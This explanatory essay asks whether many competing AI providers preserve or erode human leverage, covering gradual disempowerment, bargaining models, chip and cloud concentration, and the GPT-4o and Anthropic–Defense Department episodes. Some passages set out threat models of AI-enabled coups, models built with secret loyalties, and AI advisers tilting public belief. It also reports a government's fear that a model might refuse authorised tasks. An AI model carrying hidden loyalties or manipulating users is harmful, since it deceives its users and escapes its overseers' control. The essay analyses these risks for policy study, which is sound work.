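# Do many competing AI providers preserve human leverage or speed its loss?

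## What leverage do people have over AI, and what could rival providers add?

Most people and organisations use AI models supplied by another organisation, called a provider. Some providers sell access as a paid service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Some release a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model. Businesses use these models to write software and answer customers, governments use them in their offices, and many people talk to them at home.

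Human leverage is people's ability to change what AI companies and institutions that use AI do, because those organisations need something people can withhold. The most obvious is money, but people can also withhold labour, data, votes and legal permission. More providers should mean more leverage, since companies have more reason to please customers who can go elsewhere. There is also a reasonable case that competition reduces leverage, because providers competing for customers may drop precautions and competition makes it cheaper for everyone to do without people.

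### Why institutions have needed people

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation they depend on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in January 2025 that this could happen even if AIs were perfectly obedient and did not plot with one another. Their paper later appeared at a machine learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

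According to this argument, economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second is that they cannot run without human labour and thought. A factory owner has to pay enough to attract workers, and a state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its wage earners healthy and reasonably content. Every society so far has depended on people in this way, so it is easy to overlook how much people benefit from it.

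If AI does the work better and more cheaply, decision-makers at every level come under pressure to replace people, and those who resist are displaced by those who don't. A state that draws its revenue from AI profits has little reason to give its citizens a say. We also can't rely on one institution to rescue another, because companies that gain from replacing people can spend part of the gain on lobbying and swaying public opinion, and so weaken the government that might have restrained them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

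The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, goes through the paper's claims and finds them, if anything, too mild. He thinks ordinary people have never had much influence, and that what they have had came from their ability to strike, rebel, vote or not be around to do the work if they were crossed. He also assumes that owners will set their AI systems to act alone because that is more efficient, and that owners who insist on directing them will lose to owners who don't. This is his reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, whom he reads as assuming that every AI will have a human owner and therefore a human in control. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, made a similar argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin, saying that even if your personal AI is entirely faithful to you, ordinary competition can still turn into a race to the bottom.

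The historical premise needs qualifying. Many dictators have depended on their subjects' labour and still treated them abominably, as Mowshowitz himself points out, so being needed guarantees people only a minimum of good treatment, and sometimes a very low one. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the conclusion instead. It argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, that handing decisions to AI that shares our aims could go very well, and that refusing to do so might be the grave mistake. It also guesses that disempowerment of this kind is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Even if all that is right, it affects only how much we should mind losing leverage. It doesn't refute the claim that leverage comes from being needed, and the value of rival providers depends on that claim.

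### Users, workers and governments

"People" do not bargain with AI companies. Particular people do, with very different things in their hands.

Users, from a student with a subscription to a bank that runs its customer service on a model, have leverage through the money they pay and the data they hand over. They can change provider, though they lose some money, time, data or skill when they do.

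Workers have less leverage because their employer chooses the AI. An insurance clerk who dislikes the model she works with cannot cancel the contract. She can withhold her labour, but that gives her leverage only to the extent that her employer would struggle to replace it. A second AI provider would only give her employer more choice.

Governments are both customers and regulators of AI providers. They can switch providers, as the bank can, and they can also tax, inspect and forbid. The two roles may conflict, since a ministry that runs on one company's model has a reason to hesitate before fining that company. People also need leverage over governments themselves. In the Wiblin interview, Duvenaud describes liberal democracy as a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. If he is even partly right, a government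 with many AI suppliers could have strong leverage over them while its own citizens lose their leverage over the government.

### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the standard terms for these kinds of leverage. Exit means leaving a failing organisation by cancelling, resigning or buying elsewhere. Voice means complaining from within, in the hope that whoever is in charge will fix the problem. Competition gives people exit, and economists have tended to assume that this is enough because firms suffer when they lose sales. Hirschman gave two warnings about relying on exit.

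The most demanding customers leave first. They notice a decline early and mind it most, so they would also have complained the loudest, and once they leave, the organisation hears mainly from people who tolerate the decline. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the railways kept performing badly while lorries took their freight. Managers could fall back on public money, so the lost revenue did not frighten them, and the shippers most likely to complain had already switched to lorries.

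He also warned that rivals may merely swap dissatisfied customers. If several companies' products share a fault, each company replaces the customers it loses with customers leaving the others. Sales hold steady, so managers see nothing to fix, and customers put their effort into searching for a better product when they might have complained. If a monopolist sold the same faulty product, its customers would have no rival to switch to and would bring their complaints to it.

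There is some evidence that competition reduces voice. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, modelled complaints as part of a continuing relationship between a firm and its customers, and concluded that voice is more likely in concentrated markets. They tested this on tweets to major American airlines. People tweeted more when punctuality got worse, especially where the airline ran a large share of the flights, and airlines were also more likely to reply to customers in those markets. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, show that theory alone cannot settle how complaints vary with the structure of an industry, but their data on local telephone service gave Hirschman's conjecture considerable support. However, an airline can reply to a tweet without improving its punctuality. Passengers can also see when a flight is late,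 whereas users of an AI model often cannot tell that an answer is wrong, which probably weakens both exit and voice.

### What a rival offer is worth

The possibility of leaving can change the terms of a deal even if nobody leaves. In bargaining theory, a party's outside option is what it gets if it walks away, and the better that option is, the more the party can demand. Under equal-split bargaining, each side receives the value of its outside option and the two divide the remainder equally.

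Suppose an AI service is worth 100 to a firm and costs the provider 20 to supply, so a deal creates a gain of 80. If neither side has an alternative, each takes 40, and the firm pays 60. If a rival then makes an offer that would leave the firm with a gain of 60, only 20 of the 80 remains to divide. The firm gets 60 plus half of that 20, or 70, and the provider gets 10. The price falls from 60 to 30, even though the firm stays with its original provider.

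Now suppose a worker produces 100 for the firm and could earn 30 elsewhere. If the firm had no other way to get the job done, the same rule would give a wage of 65. If AI can do the same job for 60, the firm can make 40 without the worker. The two outside options total 70, which leaves 30 to split. The worker gets 30 plus half of that, a wage of 45. If the AI costs 30, the firm can make 70 without the worker. The outside options then total 100, so there is nothing left to split and the wage is 30, the same as the worker could earn elsewhere.

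The rival offer that cut the firm's AI bill from 60 to 30 also cut the wage from 45 to 30, so the lower price strengthens the firm as a customer but weakens the worker. The price could fall further, since the AI costs only 20 to supply. At a price of 25 the job disappears, because the firm will not pay a worker 30 for what AI can do for 25.

The sums leave a lot out. The 30 on offer elsewhere might fall if AI can do that job too, or rise if cheap AI creates new work, and models of automation disagree about which to expect. The splitting rule is also open to doubt. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) object that economists had been naive to put outside options into the formula this way. If the bargainers act strategically, an outside option affects the deal only if somebody would really take it, and in their experiment this prediction did well against the conventional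 one.

On the strategic account, a firm with no rival offer still pays 60 and keeps 40. If a rival's offer would leave it 60, the firm would switch, so the provider has to match the rival at a price of 40, compared with 30 under the simple rule. A rival offer that would leave the firm only 30 changes nothing. For the worker, an even division of the 100 gives a wage of 50. AI priced at 60 would leave the firm with 40, less than the 50 it already makes, so the threat to automate is not credible. Once the AI price drops below 50, the wage falls with it one for one until it reaches 30. The direction is the same under either rule, but the strategic account suggests that a provider adds no leverage if nobody would actually move to it, and that workers may notice nothing for some time and then see their wages fall by as much as the AI price does.

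### What competition cannot supply

In each of these bargains, one side wants what the other has. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models what happens as the AI side needs people less. Two parties, the human population and the AI population, divide one unit of resources. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the second party is the people who control it. The AI side's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. If the AI side doesn't care about people, and people can't hurt it by refusing a deal, it will give up at most 1 − θ of the resources, because that is all human cooperation adds. For example, an AI side that could produce 90 per cent of its full output alone would give up at most 10 per cent of the resources.

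A tenth might be plenty, depending on how much AI raises productivity. In the formula Mohseni uses for computations, if AI makes resources *s* times as productive in human hands, people need a share of 1/*s* to be as well off as they were before AI. A tenth is therefore just enough if the gain is tenfold. If the gain is only fivefold, people need a fifth, and the AI side would do better with no deal than with one that gave people that much.

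When several AIs bid for human partners, they raise their bids until the winner gains nothing by winning, and people collect the whole of 1 − θ. A single AI with a strong bargaining position could hold them to far less. But extra bidders cannot raise the amount people collect above 1 − θ, because competition sets the price of what people supply without creating demand for it. Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party, so the number of bidders can overstate how much competition there is.

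People also compete with one another. If the AI side can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had with no deal. Suppliers who sell jointly avoid this. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes joint selling for the people whose information AI builders use, but warns that a bargaining group on that scale may look anticompetitive, and that fear of antitrust law may keep people from organising at all.

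How far we can rely on the ceiling depends on θ, and Mohseni assumes, without deriving it, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. That may not happen if new tasks for people keep appearing. People also have a second kind of leverage in the model, the penalties they can impose on the AI side if bargaining fails. This leverage depends on the size of the penalties relative to what the AI can produce, so a fixed penalty matters less as capability grows.

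### The two views of rivalry

Those who want many AI providers argue that competition gives people the power to refuse. Users who dislike a provider's prices, privacy policy or model behavior can switch to another, which gives providers a reason to address complaints before users leave. A government with several suppliers can turn down bad terms, or fine one company without losing the service its offices rely on. Workers benefit less directly. No single company dictates how a whole trade adopts AI, and someone who loses a job can buy the same cheap tools as their old employer and set up their own business. On this view, the danger is that everyone comes to depend on one provider and can't risk offending it.

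Those who fear rivalry point to the pressures it puts on providers and their customers. A safeguard is a test, limit, refusal, delay or review that a provider adopts to prevent harm and that reduces its speed, sales or usefulness, so a careful provider may lose customers to a careless one. Price competition makes it cheaper to replace workers. The firms and governments that buy AI also compete with one another, which pushes them towards delegation. Delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person used to carry out or approve. Mowshowitz thinks that whoever insists on staying in the loop loses, even if nobody wants the result. On this view, even customers with dozens of providers to choose from could pick whichever model lets them do without the most people.

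## How many independent AI providers are there, and what if there were fewer?

In late 2026 people can choose from many chatbots, each of which sits at the end of a supply chain. Chip companies supply the processors, cloud companies put them in data centres and rent them out, model makers train and run their models on them, and phones, search engines and office software bring the models to users. If ten chatbots all need the same chip, a customer who switches from one to another still depends on that chip's maker.

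### Chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that run AI, though estimates of its share vary. It had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip, in 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a policy brief from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play* (2026) put its share at about 70 per cent of AI chips in May 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put it at about three-fifths of AI computing power that November. These falling figures don't establish a steady decline, because the first leaves out chips that are not graphics processors and the last counts computing power instead of sales. Küsters and Kullas concluded in *Competition in GenAI* (March 2026) that Nvidia's dominance had grown over the previous two years.

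Nvidia has real rivals. AMD sells graphics processors, Huawei supplies China, and Google and Amazon design their own chips. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that in one week of October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Google's chips, Oracle became the first big cloud company outside Google to offer them, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed that about $400 billion of its computing commitments depended on them. Smaller rivals were winning over customers even before Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*. A large Western buyer therefore has about four real sources of chips, and Nvidia is much bigger than the others.

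Alternatives to Nvidia are not equally open to every company. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) breaks down the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business took in one quarter. The largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) spent $60.1 billion while building chips to replace Nvidia's. AI labs and younger cloud companies spent the other $47.5 billion. In Tunguz's account, they build no competing chips and rely on Nvidia for financing, which Nvidia has been tightening. Because most of them lack an alternative, the hyperscalers, which were already enormous, are best placed to bargain with Nvidia.

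The rival chips also come from the same manufacturer. Taiwan's TSMC makes the custom chips of all five hyperscalers, as Tom's Hardware notes, as well as Nvidia's leading chips. Switching from Nvidia to Google protects a buyer against Nvidia's prices but not against an earthquake or blockade in Taiwan. A government that wants to restrain AI may welcome a bottleneck, since it would have one company to regulate instead of many. But this helps only governments with some hold over that company, and leaves the others dependent on it.

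### Cloud computing

Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 74 per cent of the world's cloud market in 2023, according to the OECD, but that market includes a great deal of ordinary business computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated who owns AI chips, converting each type into a common unit of computing power. By its estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of that computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The data miss some owners, and a chip's rated speed is an imperfect guide to its usefulness, but ownership seems to have become more concentrated while the number of model makers was rising fast.

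As Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic told prospective investors that its three main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its competitors, investors and customers. It warned that they could put their own computing needs first, and that supplying Anthropic might give them insight into its business. Anthropic has spent years building software that moves work between four makes of chip, partly so that no supplier can dictate terms to it.

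Anthropic is also looking for computing power elsewhere. It has signed deals worth up to $120.5 billion with Elon Musk's SpaceX, which runs Nvidia chips, but Musk's chatbot, Grok, competes with Claude. It has also begun leasing data centres through other partners, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years. Google and Amazon remain among its largest infrastructure partners, with $20 billion and $15 billion in potential financing. Even with revenue of $11.6 billion in a single quarter, Anthropic has found it hard to buy computing power from companies that are not also its rivals.

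Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay for its compute commitments whether or not its customers stay, and the customers can leave at any time. Forlini puts the commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, some of them lasting twenty years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion, which is about Forlini's total plus the SpaceX deals and the leases. These commitments may give customers leverage, because a provider with such large fixed bills badly needs their money. But if many customers left, the cloud companies would still expect payment, and the number of independent model makers might fall.

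Smaller cloud companies may have more opportunities in future. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips working together, which favours the hyperscalers. Fine-tuning (adapting an existing model with a little more training) and inference (running a finished model to answer requests) can both run on fewer chips. CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025) suggests that smaller clouds could serve developers who mainly do these two things, but warns that such developers come to depend on whoever made the original model.

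### Models

Competition has grown most in models. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453 over the same period. Many of these models are no use to a buyer who needs the best, so the OECD also tracks the "AI Economic Frontier", the highest performance available at each price. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight, and a model typically stays there for only a few months.

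Eight is a reasonable count of independent providers for a company that will buy from anyone. That count is too high for many governments, because developers in the United States and China make the overwhelming majority of leading models. A European ministry that distrusts both countries has very little choice, and one that rules out only China must choose mostly among companies subject to the US government.

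The eight developers also aren't all independent of one another. Anthropic, for example, buys cloud computing from Google, which is a shareholder in Anthropic. A bank that switches from Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude therefore still sends Google some of its money, and Google gains again if Anthropic prospers. But switching does let the bank escape a bad policy at Google, because Anthropic sets its own prices and decides how Claude behaves.

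### Distribution

Most people use the assistant that comes with their phone, search engine or office software without comparing models first, and the companies that control those products choose the assistant. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, describes several early disputes over this control. Italy's competition authority opened proceedings over Meta's decision to preinstall its own assistant in WhatsApp. After Apple built ChatGPT into the iPhone's software, Musk accused Apple of rigging its app rankings in ChatGPT's favour and threatened to sue. Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent had entered customers' accounts while posing as a human visitor.

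The Amazon case concerns a newer kind of control, which companies have over AI agents that need their websites to do a job. These companies can decide which agents to let in, and some of them sell agents of their own. As a result, a user might have eight excellent models to choose from but be able to place an order with only one of them.

A few companies decide what people see first, although the alternatives at this stage are in principle almost unlimited, since anyone can open a browser and type in another chatbot's address. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) argues that people's habit of taking every question to one general-purpose assistant keeps specialised models from finding users even where they perform better. The argument is plausible, though several of its authors have an interest in it because they work for Martian, which sells software that routes questions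 to different models.

### Why market shares disagree

Market share ought to show which of these companies matter most. *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) examines four ways of measuring it: turnover, token volume, downloads and web traffic. It finds that comparable data covering the whole market are hard to get.

Each measure leaves something out. Turnover misses free users and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines. Web traffic misses companies that connect to a model directly from their software. Download counts don't measure how much a model is used afterwards, and they exclude models that their makers keep private. Tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, come closest to measuring work done, but counting them gives cheap and expensive work the same weight.

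The last problem can reverse a ranking. Suppose one company handles 90 per cent of all tokens and charges $1 per million, while another handles 10 per cent and charges $20. For every 100 million tokens they handle together, the first earns $90 and the second earns $200, so the second has 69 per cent of the revenue. This price gap is realistic, since Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that premium companies charged 10 to 30 times as much per token as the cheapest.

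Three rankings from the summer of 2026 had different leaders. OpenAI led in consumer use. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had lost ground to Gemini but still had more than a billion monthly users. Chinese companies led in tokens used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. *Chinese AI models overtake ChatGPT, Google's Gemini in global usage* (The News International, 2026) found only one American company, Anthropic, in the top five. Anthropic ranked first by revenue in July, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'*, even though it charged more than its competitors.

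All three can be right, and which one matters depends on the kind of power being considered. Revenue shows which providers' customers have the most money to withhold. Consumer use is a better guide to influence over what the public believes. OpenRouter's figures mainly show what happens when switching is easy, because its customers are developers who have chosen a service built for switching. In one count by Tunguz, models with downloadable weights had 69.1 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, though Tunguz adds that OpenRouter is not the whole AI economy. Hospitals and tax offices, for example, may not behave the same way.

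Thomas concludes that when market shares can't be measured properly, competition authorities should stop treating them as a separate step and look directly at how companies affect competition. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, is also sceptical of shares, but because a large share can vanish quickly where products are free and people use several at once, as the rapid rise of Grok and DeepSeek showed. Their rise is good evidence that new companies can enter the model market, but poor evidence that they can enter the chip market, since both companies trained their models on Nvidia's chips.

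### What a change of leader proves

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association for technology companies, makes the most confident case that AI is competitive. Its study (CCIA 2026), prepared by the consultancy RBB Economics and published in November, covers the whole supply chain and recommends vigilance rather than broad regulation in advance. The leader on a well-known coding leaderboard changed 13 times in 22 months. In 2025, 28 firms released more than 90 models. Of the companies surveyed, 78 per cent use at least two families of models and 59 per cent use at least three. On one large gateway for developers, the combined share of usage held by the three biggest American model makers fell from about 72 per cent to 29 per cent in a year.

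CCIA represents companies that would be subject to any new regulation, so its choice of statistics deserves some suspicion. Its main finding still holds up, because the OECD, which has no such interest, also finds that models rarely stay in the lead for long. But the statistics don't show who took the lead, so thirteen changes of leader could mean thirteen newcomers or three large companies taking turns. The three companies also may not have lost any business when their share fell from 72 to 29 per cent. Codesota found that traffic on OpenRouter grew elevenfold in a year, and if CCIA's gateway grew as fast, the three companies' usage rose more than fourfold.

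CCIA also reports that startups took 63 per cent of the revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36 per cent the year before. But an application startup usually pays a model maker, which pays a cloud company, which has bought chips from Nvidia, so new startups can bring more money to the older companies that supply them.

In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, Aoki (2026), of Japan's Fair Trade Commission, proposes a fuller set of six indicators: market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility (how often positions change), switching, and access to strategic inputs. Their weights can differ between technologies and over time. CCIA's evidence is strong on innovation, mobility and switching, but much thinner on access to inputs, where other signs suggest weaker competition. According to the OECD, the five largest American technology companies made $400 billion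 of capital investments in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were $660 billion. New model makers can avoid spending on that scale by renting computing power, which is why so many have appeared, but they then depend on a supplier that may well sell a competing model.

In late 2026, users have a fair amount of choice among models, but model makers have rather little choice among suppliers. Neither fact directly benefits workers. A government's position depends mostly on whether the chip designers and cloud companies are within its jurisdiction.

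### If one provider pulled ahead

Choice among models might not last. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a very small group could end up making all the important decisions about the future. Like the argument about gradual disempowerment, it starts with the need for labour. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million today. Their leaders have had to persuade those people that the work was at least tolerable, a step that a leader with an AI workforce could skip.

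Whoever had the best AI would gain the most from this. If AI learns to do AI research, each generation of systems can help build a better one, and the first developer to reach that point might take a very large lead. Rankings of public models might not show that lead, because companies already use some models they have not released.

80,000 Hours describes three ways such a lead could turn into political power, and thinks they are most dangerous in combination. The first is seizing control of a government. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought note that coups have needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI could remove that need if a head of state had military systems that obeyed them personally. It could also do this if a developer gave its systems secret loyalties, so that they appeared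 to serve the state but actually served someone else, or if a few people had exclusive access to AI that was very good at strategy or hacking.

Rival developers help more against some of these dangers than others. Exclusive access ends as soon as another developer has an equally good system. Secret loyalties become easier to find, since outsiders can inspect a suspect model with equally capable tools. Competition may do nothing to stop a president from ordering weapons designed to obey the president openly, because one willing supplier is enough.

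The second way is through wealth. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI might earn trillions of dollars a year, and if it kept growing faster than everyone else, it would eventually own nearly everything. For example, a company with 1 per cent of world output that grew by 50 per cent a year, while the rest of the world grew by 5 per cent, would have 99 per cent after about 26 years. 80,000 Hours stresses that many things could interrupt this growth, and a strong competitor is the most obvious, since it would force prices down and take some of the profit. A competitor would not solve the problem that Kulveit and colleagues saw in governments living off AI revenue, which arises however many companies pay that revenue.

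The third way is through what people believe. If everyone takes advice from AI, a developer could tilt that advice in its own favour, and people would find it harder to notice this or organise against it. A second provider allows a second opinion, but that helps only if the two providers' interests differ. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, a president wants to block a merger between the two leading AI companies. Citizens ask their AI advisers about the merger. Most of these advisers run on one of the two companies' models, and the advisers argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest.

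Competition among AI developers protects workers least. Even if having several developers kept any one of them from ruling everyone else, most people might still have nothing they could withhold to bargain with.

### Would fewer developers be safer?

80,000 Hours also gives the main arguments for having only one developer. A sole developer would have no competitor to beat and so less reason to skimp on safety. The risk of somebody using AI to make a biological weapon would also be much lower if only one organisation had AI capable of helping. Anthropic's prospectus supports the first argument. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic says that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow down alone. A company without rivals could not give that reason for hurrying, though its owners might still want to make money sooner.

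Security is another argument for having fewer providers. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model, and a single developer would have fewer sites to guard and more money to spend on guarding them.

Hadshar and Davidson examined these claims in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Some proposals would merge all Western AGI efforts into one project. Hadshar and Davidson agree that this would end the race between Western companies, but not the race with China, which it might speed up or slow down. They find the effect on security just as unclear. A single project could still have many people and components to protect, a government could help several companies with their security, and one project holding everything worth stealing might provoke larger and earlier attacks.

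The effect on power is easier to predict. A single project would have no Western rival to check it, it would probably be closer to the government, and the public might get less access to what it built. Hadshar and Davidson recommend trying to make either arrangement go well rather than pushing for a merger. Their case against a merger is weakest if racing is likely to cause a catastrophe by itself, because a balance of power doesn't help people who die in the catastrophe. 80,000 Hours answers that regulation, agreements between countries and better safety techniques could reduce that danger without a monopoly, and that a contest to become the one surviving developer might be the most reckless race, but it does not claim to know which effect is larger.

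A government that kept several developers and regretted it could still merge them. Splitting up a single developer would be much harder if the government already relied on it for advice, revenue and defence. But if the government waited to decide, one developer might get so far ahead that nobody else could make the decision.

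## Can customers, governments and staff change a provider by leaving it?

A choice of AI providers gives people leverage only if leaving one, or threatening to, changes what it does. Since August 2025, ChatGPT's users, the US government and AI companies' own staff have all tried to change a provider this way.

### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, to which some users had become deeply attached. Users got no notice period, and their old conversations opened in the new model (Willison, 2025). Complaints soon filled an online question session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, some of whom had been cancelling, according to *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025).

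These users wanted GPT-4o, and no rival sold it. Their cancellations gave OpenAI a reason to listen, and it learned from their complaints what to fix. In Hirschman's terms, OpenAI seems to have responded mainly to voice (the complaints), backed by exit (the cancellations). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had asked for more time to move their creative work and other tasks to a new model.

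OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, six months after restoring it. Altman had said that OpenAI would "watch usage" when deciding how long to keep old models (Roth, *OpenAI Reintroduces GPT-4o in ChatGPT After User Backlash Over GPT-5*). By February, only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If that figure covers all users, it understates demand, since only subscribers could choose the model. Users protested again, and Fortune (2026) reported that thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived during one live interview with Altman, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

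A company that decides by usage figures will give little to a small group, however strongly its members feel. It isn't obvious that OpenAI should have given GPT-4o's users more. The Decoder describes the model as known for a complacent, people-pleasing style, so they may have used their leverage to preserve a fault in it.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is a much more powerful customer. It had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of their dispute almost day by day.

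In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that kill without a human decision). It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The department held that the law should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should have no veto. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either limit.

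On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude but said that the department "had many other vendors to choose from", none of which had raised these concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, which would treat Claude as indispensable rather than dangerous.

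Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defence.

OpenAI announced a deal that same Friday to replace Claude with ChatGPT in classified settings, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By 1 May the department had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office: SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the maker of Grok), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Google's agreement allows use for "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters story carried by Hiru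 News.

Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, said in September that about 90 per cent of the department's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October the technology chief of Palantir, whose Maven system had run on Claude, said that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reason to make the move sound easy, but the department did leave, and other companies gave it the terms that Anthropic had refused.

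It also got a good deal from Anthropic before the break, since Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the talks.

### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had applied the label under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand and had gone beyond the statute. But she also wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so the ruling did not oblige anyone to buy Claude.

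The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the department on 25 September. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

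It is hard to say how far a buyer must trust a supplier that disapproves of some of what the buyer does. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The department replied that Anthropic could build its views into a model before delivery. The military tests each model before using it, but nobody can test every situation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the government's position on planning grounds, arguing that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves the military uncertain in the middle of an operation. That is a fair reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

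### Purchasing rules as bargaining power

Losing the contract would not have hurt Anthropic much. Its $200 million, spread evenly over two years, comes to $25 million a quarter, about 0.2 per cent of the $11.6 billion that Anthropic has since taken in a single quarter. The order to contractors was a bigger threat. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

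Unlike an ordinary customer, a government that leaves a provider can take other customers with it. Judge Lin called the order to contractors a "secondary boycott" and ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose it. The Washington ruling leaves the department a narrower power to exclude a company from defence work. But in its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that even this gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

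A government can also influence providers through purchasing rules, without punishing any of them. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. When a large buyer sets the same term for every provider, a company that objects has to give up the business, knowing that a rival will probably sign.

Suppose each supplier has an 80 per cent chance of refusing a government's demand, and they decide independently. A government with only one possible supplier would get its way 20 per cent of the time. With four, the chance that all of them refuse is about 41 per cent (0.8⁴), so the government would get its way about 59 per cent of the time. In practice its odds are probably better still, because suppliers that saw what happened to Anthropic are less likely to refuse.

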